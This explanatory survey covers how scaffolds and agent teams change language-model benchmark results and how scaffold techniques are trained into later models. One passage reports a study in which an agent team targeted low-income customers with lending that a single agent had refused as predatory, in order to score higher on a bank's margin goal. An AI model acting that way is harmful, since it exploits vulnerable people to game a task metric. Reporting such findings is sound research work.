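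A model sometimes does better in its developer's own scaffold. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether agents could improve small language models by training them further. The developer's scaffold scored higher than OpenCode, an open-source alternative, in every comparison except one, in which Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenCode. Most of the OpenCode results came from a single run each, so the smaller differences may be noise.

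### A controlled experiment on GAIA

Leaderboards collect runs that different people set up differently. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and published his hypotheses before collecting data. He tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

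Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder questions, scoring 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56% in ReAct. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This was true of the three Anthropic models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the weakest to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, their gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained as much as the weakest. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points.

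The 28-point gap for Opus depends heavily on how failed runs are counted. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service made many runs fail, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Starace gets 28 by leaving out the runs with that fault, which he considers the corrected reading, but the scaffolds then no longer face exactly the same mix of questions.

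The ReAct version also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. For Opus, the two scaffolds with identical tools did not clearly differ on the harder questions, so its 28 points may come from the tools, the structure or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the fault didn't affect, is a better example of the effect of structure alone. With identical tools, it got 86% of the harder questions right when it planned first and 75% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Planning first was also cheaper, at $0.23 per correct answer instead of $0.41.

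Starace ran all the models with extended reasoning switched off to save money, so the gaps might differ in normal use. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were missing some runs. The answers are public, so some models may have seen them in training, though that alone would not explain why one model's score changes with its scaffold.

Small samples can make such gaps look more certain than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores on a customer-service test differed by 26.7 points between two scaffolds. The test had 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the difference amounts to four tasks.

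### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, the foundation behind the test ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, which cost about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which cost about $19,000.

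The two harnesses differ mainly in what they preserve between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which summarizes a long history. Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness.

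OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the interface that has these settings, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra suggest the same effect.

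People comparing models can easily mix up the two scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the new model added about 55 points in the same scaffold. At the maximum reasoning setting, the new scaffold added about 36 points with the same model (from 62.7% to 98.6%). Even this comparison is slightly biased against the scaffold, because a system that starts from 62.7% can gain at most 37.3 points.

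The gain looks even larger with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for the model. In August, NVIDIA reported that the same model scored 100% on the 25 public games, completing all 183 levels, when run in AVO. This agent system stores what it has learned and has a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck.

The 70-point gap between these scores doesn't measure what AVO adds, as NVIDIA warns. ARC Prize's figure comes from unpublished games, while AVO played public ones, which anyone can study and adjust a scaffold to. The reasoning settings also differed. Another system, VISTA, completed the same public levels with Opus 5, though it took 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624, so finishing the games didn't require AVO's particular design. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler scaffold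 for Opus 5 with a command line, basic file tools and a searchable log of every move. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it suggests that the main benefit came from letting the model look back at what had happened and test its ideas with code.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study uses as its baseline. Replacing a poor scaffold with a good one can add 30 points or more, but switching between good scaffolds often adds very little. METR compared good scaffolds with each other. The leaderboard data and the ARC-AGI-3 results are closer to comparing a poor scaffold with a good one, because at least one scaffold didn't give the model something useful or made the work awkward.

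This also affects claims about how much variation scaffolds "explain". If two models differ by 10 points in any scaffold, and two scaffolds differ by 4 points with any model, the choice of model accounts for 86% of the variance among the four scores. If we replace the weaker scaffold with one that scores 40 points below the better scaffold with either model, the choice of scaffold accounts for 94%, even though the models still differ by 10 points. So Gundlach and colleagues and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* could both be right about their own data, but neither share can be generalized to AI as a whole.

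What a model needs from its scaffold depends on the task. In a long game, a model that can't remember its earlier moves can't recover them. In a software task, much of the relevant history is in the files, which an agent with a command line can read again. This is probably one reason very plain scaffolds do so well at programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes from published programming results that more complex scaffolds are not reliably better. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) finds that for strong models, adding search trees or teams of workers to a plain coding agent often lowers performance.

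Some gains also come from using more computation. LATS used about 80 times the computation of a single answer, whereas the Provider Adapter made Astra both better and cheaper. Gains from extra computation can be hard to separate from gains from better design. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a small change to an agent's prompt raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 set-ups and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test, but had small and mixed effects on command-line tasks. The change also increased the cost, and the study does not establish whether the agent used its information better or simply did more thinking.

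*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. So METR's finding that two scaffolds give similar time horizons doesn't mean they are interchangeable for a particular job. A company that cares about one kind of task may gain a lot from switching scaffolds, even if the model's average score stays the same.

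The survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified, another selection of problems from SWE-bench, let us compare scaffolds and models fairly directly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, they ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. Moving from the older model to Opus 4 within one scaffold added 24 points. Switching from the worst scaffold to the best therefore improved the older model's score by almost as much as moving to the better model did, though someone who already had a good scaffold had far less to gain from switching. The spread among the newer models may be narrower partly because fewer of the test's problems were still hard for them, and Starace's results with Opus 4.7 are a reason not to assume that it will keep shrinking.

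## When a team of agents beats a single agent

The planner-actor-rater scaffold in Starace's experiment was almost a small team, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without it. Many products now start subagents anyway, so it is important to know when several agents do better than one.

### Four ways to organise a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four designs for a team of agents. Suppose a bank wants a report on whether a supermarket chain can repay a loan. In an independent team, each agent researches the whole question alone, and a program joins their reports without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives the accounts to one agent and the news to another, checks what they find and may send them back to do more research. A decentralised team has no leader, and the agents criticise each other's findings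 over several rounds until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other directly.

The number of turns per task varied widely between these designs in the Google and MIT study. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, independent teams 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The average budget was 4,800 tokens per attempt. Spread evenly, that is about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team.

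### What a summary leaves out

Agents in a team usually see each other's messages but not the work behind them. One agent might read a forty-page lease and tell the next that the tenant can leave with six months' notice, without mentioning that this applies only from 2030. If the next agent needs the date, it has to ask or guess.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe this loss with information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's input, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

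I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The reason is simple. An agent that has C could always write the message M itself, ignore everything else and answer exactly as the team would have. The best possible answer from C is therefore at least as good as the best possible answer from M.

Unlike the best possible reader, real models overlook things in long inputs, so a good summary could help a model that would otherwise miss the relevant line. The inequality also assumes that all the team's information fits into one agent's input, but ten thousand court records would not fit.

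### The same budget for one agent and for several

Teams usually use more computation than single agents, so a team that wins may only show that more computation helps. Tran and Kiela of Stanford tried to remove this advantage by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding which university a novelist attended and then when it was founded.

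Across four models and two sets of questions, a single agent with a cap of 1,000 tokens got 41.8% right on average. The best team design, in which two agents debated, got 38.8%. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single agent got 42.6% and the best team got 42.3%. Teams had the higher average only with a cap of 100 tokens, which was too low for either a team or a single agent to reason usefully.

The result is less clear for the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder set of questions, debate beat the plain single agent by 3 to 5 points at every token cap of 500 or more. Tran and Kiela treat these differences as ties because the margins of error overlap. When they told the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering, the gap shrank by more than half on average.

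A single agent and a team also get some different questions right. Tran and Kiela looked at 1,175 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both alone and as a sequential team, in which each agent does one step and passes on the result. The single agent got 124 right that the team missed, and the team got 72 right that the single agent missed. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent did. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent had missed, but at other times the team drifted away from the question.

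The main exception to the single agent's advantage was corrupted input. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the input with random tokens, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics never put the team ahead, which is a little surprising, because a team seems well suited to filtering out such material. They ran this test with only one small model. Few real documents are that corrupted, though a very bad scan might come close to 70%.

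### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The Stanford questions involved no tools, but Kim and colleagues used six benchmarks to test agents that could browse, run programs and edit files. They compared a single agent with the four team designs across 260 configurations, using up to nine models and keeping the prompts, tools and intended budget the same. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with two of the team designs.

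| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news while another went through company filings. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%.

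The Minecraft tasks were mostly short recipes. A single agent made a diorite wall in three actions. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and all three could see the inventory. The team used up its budget discussing the task.

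The token budgets may not have matched as closely as Kim and colleagues intended. They report that a single agent achieved five times as many successes per token as a hybrid team, yet the two solved almost the same share of tasks (46.6% and 45.2%). The teams therefore probably used more tokens in total, perhaps on messages. If so, their losses are more striking and their gains less impressive.

A team can also score higher by doing something a single agent refuses to do. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme in which teams beat single agents on the business goal in all 12 simulated tasks. In one task, a bank wanted higher margins on new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and it scored 0.1 out of 1 on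 the business goal. The team targeted customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict each configuration's performance. It implies that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This makes some sense, because a good agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while coordination takes as much work as before. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases.

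The 45% threshold is less certain than it looks. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be alike. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant. Their data also include exceptions. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9% of office tasks, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent that solved only 34.4% of command-line tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

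The statistical model has a modest fit. Its R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations it was not fitted to. A simpler version based only on the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added very little.

The full model was much better at choosing a design, picking the best of the five options in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone. A forecast can get every score wrong and still rank the designs correctly. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting scores on a new benchmark was much harder. A company with a new kind of task should probably test both a single agent and a team on a sample of it.

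### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams, in which the orchestrator checks the work, 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* wrongly describes them as errors compounding up to 17 times faster than with a single agent. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, so the independent teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

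The independent teams had no way to correct a mistake, because a program just joined their answers together. A majority vote would have caught some errors, as long as the agents didn't all make the same ones.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, identifies 14 ways teams of agents fail, which Kim and colleagues describe in three groups. Specification failures come from how people set up the task, such as telling two agents each to write the final report. In failures of alignment between agents, one might give sales in thousands and another read them as millions. Verification failures include a reviewer approving a program after checking only that it starts.

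Central checking can more than offset some of the information lost in summaries. Agents in centralised teams left out information they had already found at a rate of 8.3%, compared with a baseline of 16% to 25%. Adding more channels between agents did not help further. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages, was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Teams also make poor use of their best members. Infobae describes research from Emory and Stanford in which teams did worse than their most capable agent, even when told which one it was. They tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

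### How many agents

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to seven agents on 89 command-line tasks. The three-agent team had a solver, a tester and a summariser. The larger teams added agents to explore the system first, plan the work or approve the result. With GPT-5-mini, one agent solved 29.6% of the tasks, three solved 34.1%, five solved 34.8% and seven solved 31.5%.

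Performance peaked at five agents, but the difference between three and five agents was less than one task out of 89. The decline at seven agents came largely from the time limit. The seven-agent team ran out of time on about 50 tasks in each run, compared with about three for the single agent. The team might have done better with more time, but a company with a deadline would have the same problem.

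Sander and colleagues did not hold computation constant. Three agents wrote about twice as many tokens as one, and seven about four times as many, so the results can't show whether adding a tester helps more than letting the solver work for longer. In 70% of the five-agent runs, no tester or approver ever sent the work back. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept earlier agents' understanding of the task.

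The much weaker GPT-5-nano solved 9.7% of the tasks alone and 10.5% with five or seven agents. Together with the 45% rule, this suggests that teams are most useful in a middle range, where the model can do the parts of a job but often fails at the whole. The best team size probably also varies by model. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in decentralised teams.

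### Paying for a team

The models in these experiments are now fairly old. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tests two recent ones, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each built 50 web applications from written specifications. In the team version, a lead agent could give parts of the work to up to five subagents at once. Other agents tested each application by clicking through it, and its score is the share of tests it passed.

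| Model and reasoning effort | Setup | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | Single | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | Single | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
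| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Of the four score differences, only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005). That gain is an exception to the 45% rule, because Sol already scored 77.6% alone. But Vals AI did not equalise spending, so the extra computation may explain the gain. Sol gained more (11.4 points) working alone at maximum effort, although this cost more than the medium-effort team and took three times as long.

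Each setup ran only once, and the test could easily have missed a real benefit. For Opus at maximum effort, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Even so, that team cost 30 times as much as a single Opus agent at medium effort but scored only 1.7 points higher. Most of the added cost came from repetition, because each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the software resends both to the model with every call.

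Switching models could be a better use of the money. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than Sol's best team and cost less than half as much.

### How much time a team can save

The two leads also divided the work differently. Sol's lead gave parts of the application to several subagents within the first few minutes, and at maximum effort the team finished about 11 minutes sooner than the single agent. Opus's lead usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together and then sent out builders and testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the one before, so at maximum effort the team took more than twice as long as a single agent.

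Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most time that a team can save. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and there are s agents, the job gets faster by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If a job would take one agent ten hours, and eight of those hours can be divided among several agents, ten agents would need two hours for the sequential part and 0.8 hours for the rest. They would finish in 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents would still need just over two hours, and no number of agents could do the job more than five times as fast as one. These figures don't include time spent communicating or waiting.

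*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law with teams of one to five agents. Each job had 20 small programming tasks, and the jobs differed in how many tasks depended on earlier ones. Extra agents sped up jobs with mostly independent tasks the most, as the law predicts, though the speed-ups generally stayed below its limit. On jobs with mostly dependent tasks, teams with assigned work were only 1.13 times as fast as one agent on average and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

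When the agents chose their own tasks, the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organising team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the parts they depended on existed, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The number of pairs of agents that can talk to each other also grows quickly, from 10 in a team of five to 45 in a team of ten. One advantage of self-organising was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one had not yet started.

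Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a similar problem in pairs of coding agents, which lost nearly half their capability when they had to share the work. The senior author, Diyi Yang, attributes the loss to a lack of social skill, not coding skill.

### Agents trained to work together

If she is right, training could change these results. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models among other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to pursue goals together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. OpenAI's Noam Brown thinks earlier research relied on designs that needed too much human guidance. That criticism could apply to most of the experiments above, in which researchers fixed the roles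 or the order of work in advance.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that extra agents mainly let a system solve more problems in a given time, and that adding more soon stops helping with harder problems. The mathematical result is some evidence against him, but we can't tell from it what one agent with the same total budget would have achieved. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because thousands of agents can try different approaches and a proof checker can reject the formal proofs that fail.

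## How system techniques are absorbed into later models

OpenAI's training of agents in groups follows a pattern that goes back about a decade. Engineers find a technique that works in the software around a model, and a developer then trains a later model to do the same thing without that software.

Suppose the scaffold in the discount-code example makes the model run the shop's tests after every patch. The model's developer can collect thousands of such runs from many codebases and train the next model to imitate those in which the tests passed. Or it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new tasks, a passing test counts as a reward, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. If either method works, the next model runs the tests without being told to, and the developer can remove that rule from the scaffold.

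Training a new model on a scaffold's output works because sampling and testing answers produces correct ones more often than the model does alone, and those are better training examples than the model's ordinary output. A bad test does lasting damage because the next model also learns from the wrong answers that passed.

### A small experiment

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using one scaffold for maths and another for classification. The maths scaffold has the model write a plan and then use it to solve the problem, which raised the average score on four sets of competition problems from 25.6% to 43.5%. The classification scaffold fetches similar past cases, drafts an answer and compares the draft with cases that support or contradict it.

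During training, the model answers each question without the scaffold. A frozen copy of the original model, which has the scaffold's output in its input, then gives its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Training reduces the average over all tokens of

D( p₀(next token | question, scaffold output, answer so far), p(next token | question, answer so far) )

where p₀ is the frozen copy, p is the model in training and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The model gradually learns to write as if it had the plan in front of it.

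On a test of predicting criminal charges, Qwen scored 55.3 alone and 60.2 with the scaffold. After training, it scored 69.5 without the scaffold and 68.4 with it. On a chemistry test, putting the scaffold back lowered the trained model's accuracy from 90.8% to 83.6%.

Only part of the improvement came from the scaffold, because the model was also trained on 10,000 labelled examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a scaffold, reached 62.4 on the legal test and 90.0% on the chemistry test. Learning from the scaffold therefore added about 7 points in law and less than 1 in chemistry. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model can absorb a habit such as breaking a problem into steps, but not live access to a tool or a source of information.

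### From AlphaGo to o1

Schiestle and Imbrie, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call the absorption of system techniques into later models "system-to-model innovation". It is one of four routes they describe, since a new model can also inspire another model or a new system, and a system can inspire another system. System-to-model innovation interests them most because it lets people who have never trained a frontier model influence the next one.

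The first case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to estimate who was winning, and a search program that used both to look ahead. The networks first learned from games between human experts. In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which replaced them with a single network that did both jobs and learned only by playing against itself. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips where AlphaGo had used 48.

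This score doesn't isolate the effect of merging the networks, because DeepMind also changed the training data, among other things. AlphaGo Zero still used a search program outside the network to look ahead before each move, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected.

Their second case is the step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's o1, which began as a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way without an instruction from the user or a prompt template, and reported that o1 did better the longer it reasoned. The method spread quickly. In November 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that beat o1 on two maths benchmarks, and Alibaba released its own reasoning model a week later. Models trained this way no longer need the instruction, but they still use extra computation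 to write out their reasoning.

In the other two cases, less of the system moved into the model or the change had less influence. OneGen, from researchers with Ant Group, uses one model to both find documents and write the answer, but the documents stay in an outside store. Schiestle and Imbrie found no evidence that many developers had adopted it. In the last case, researchers at the Center for AI Safety had built "control vectors", which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, for example to make it more honest. They then developed "circuit breakers", a form of training that makes the model itself interrupt harmful outputs.

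The circuit breakers work came from a nonprofit, academics and a start-up, which supports the claim that outsiders can contribute. But four selected successes show only that system techniques can end up in models, not what share of them do.

### Learning to direct a team

By 2026, developers were also training models to handle orchestration. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained an open-weight model to start subagents and give them tasks. Reinforcement learning changed only the orchestrator, while the subagents were frozen earlier versions of the model. If all the agents had been trained together, it would have been unclear which one had caused a wrong final answer.

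The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the team did the task. Training on this alone can lead to "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself and training never tests whether a team would do better. The first term therefore rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Because it can collect that reward by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, the second term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, which left only the reward for the result of the task.

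Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents that take 12, 3 and 3 steps, the total is 13 critical steps. If it divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 6 steps and the total is 7. The training tasks did not include instructions to use subagents, but many were too long for one agent to finish within the limits.

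On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone, 74.9% with software that cleared old material from its input, and 78.4% with a swarm of subagents. The swarm helped even though the system already scored far above 45%, the point where teams should stop helping under Kim and colleagues' rule. On a test of collecting many items of information, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These are the developer's own figures, and a swarm also does more work than a single agent, so we can't credit the whole gain to the training.

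Other companies have disclosed less. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, treats K2.5 as the only industrial system it covers whose developer explicitly disclosed such training. The survey notes that OpenAI's Codex could run agents in parallel, but does not claim that OpenAI had trained a model to direct them. OpenAI now trains some models among other agents, according to the reporting on agent swarms. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 directed subagents in Vals AI's tests, but the tests don't show how it learned to do so.

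### Training inside the scaffold

A developer can also train a model in the same scaffold that customers will use. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this with training in a bare scaffold and adding a more informative one afterwards. Training in the final scaffold worked better for every model and scaffold tested. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 20.7 points with one scaffold and 22.5 with another. For a smaller model, brief extra training in the new scaffold closed part of the gap.

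This may be why models often did better in their developer's own scaffold in *PostTrainBench*, and it gives an advantage to companies that make both. But it also makes the model and scaffold depend on each other. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that after engineers have tuned a scaffold to a weaker model, training that model to copy a stronger model's complete runs can make it work less well with the scaffold. Correcting the weaker model at the points where it went wrong kept the two working well together.

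*Co-Harness* (2026) proposes a repeating cycle in which the developer repairs the scaffold after failures, then trains the model on runs from the repaired scaffold. The developer keeps the scaffold after the model has learned from it, because it produces new training data for the next round.

### The case that scaffolds fade

The AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs, which helped for a while, but simpler programs that made better use of growing computing power eventually beat those programs. People often cite the essay against elaborate scaffolds. Its argument counts more against hand-written roles and workflows than against sampling many answers and testing them, because Sutton's general methods included search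 as well as learning.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested whether teams of agents lose their advantage as models improve. They repeated tests that the designers of three such teams had run with ChatGPT, this time using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer Google model.

| Team design and test | ChatGPT, single | ChatGPT, team | Gemini, single | Gemini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
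| MetaGPT, short programs | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Self-collaboration, short programs | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Debate, school maths | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The teams' advantage fell from 8–21 points to 3 or less, partly because the newer model left fewer errors to fix. The teams also removed a smaller share of those errors. This share fell from 63% to 31% for MetaGPT, from 33% to 6% for self-collaboration, and from 35% to 13% for debate.

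Not all of the study's results fit this trend neatly. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, the number of questions that only the team got right hardly changed, and neither did the number that only the single agent got right, so the team's net advantage must have stayed about the same. Teams also kept a consistent advantage on AIME, a hard maths competition, although they used 220 times as many input tokens. This suggests that a team's advantage moves to harder problems as models improve, at least for a while.

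*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* provides newer evidence from machine-learning competitions, in which an agent has a day and one powerful chip to build the best predictor it can. The paper compares scaffolds with the same model, hardware and time limit. In the most basic scaffold, the model could only write a complete program and read the error messages. Letting it run commands and edit files brought the largest improvement in the study. Once the model could do this, the choice among four search strategies made no statistically significant difference.

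The simplest agent was a single long session with a few tools and a reminder to keep working. With the model GLM 5.2, it won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four specialist scaffolds. In a smaller set of competitions, encouraging the agent to delegate lowered its medal rate from 55.7% to 45.2%, though that difference could be due to chance. Running three agents that could message each other lowered it to 33.3%. The simplest agent's logs help to explain why it needed so little support. It organised its own search instead of having a scaffold impose one. It first built one general program and spent the rest of the run changing it, so it could reuse its code. It kept trying unusual techniques throughout, though it focused more on raising its score towards the end.

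The study's explanation is that training has taught models to do what the scaffolds used to do for them. Consistent with this, one specialist scaffold did have a higher average with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model. But the study didn't test a model in every scaffold before and after such training. Another possible explanation is that some elaborate parts of the scaffolds never helped much, since earlier studies rarely compared scaffolds with the same model and hardware.

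### The case that they persist

Even the simplest agent in that study needed a command line, a file system and a way to submit its work. Training can teach a model when to use these tools, but it can't provide them. Tools helped even a strong reasoner like Kimi K2.5, which scored 30.1% without them and 50.2% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

Training can't supply current facts either, because a model's parameters stay fixed until the next training run. Schiestle and Imbrie therefore expect military planning tools to need retrieval until models can learn continuously while in use. If continuous learning became practical, models could absorb some retrieval too.

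Better models may also make new external components worthwhile. A model that can't read a circuit diagram gains nothing from circuit-design software, but a better one might. *HarnessX* (2026) argues that a fixed scaffold can hold a model back, because a newly learned ability goes unused if the scaffold never provides the tools or information that call for it. The GAIA experiment fits this view, since stronger models were not consistently less sensitive to their scaffolds. So does GPT-6 Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3, which came largely from software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning but gave it no advice about how to play.

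Components outside the model can still save time or money after they stop improving the answer. A swarm of agents can read a hundred web pages at once, but a single agent, however capable, has to read them in order. In the machine-learning competitions, the simple agent's model calls cost $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for one specialist scaffold, because the simple agent kept resending its whole history. The saving mattered little there because renting the chip cost more than either, but it could matter a lot in a customer-service system with millions of short conversations.

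### What moves and what stays

Much of the dispute arises because "scaffold" refers both to instructions and to access to data, tools and memory. Sutton's argument and the competition results are mostly about instructions, such as who should plan and which idea to try next, while the case for persistence is mostly about access. Many techniques include some of each, and training tends to move only the instructions into the model.

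| Technique | What the model can learn | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
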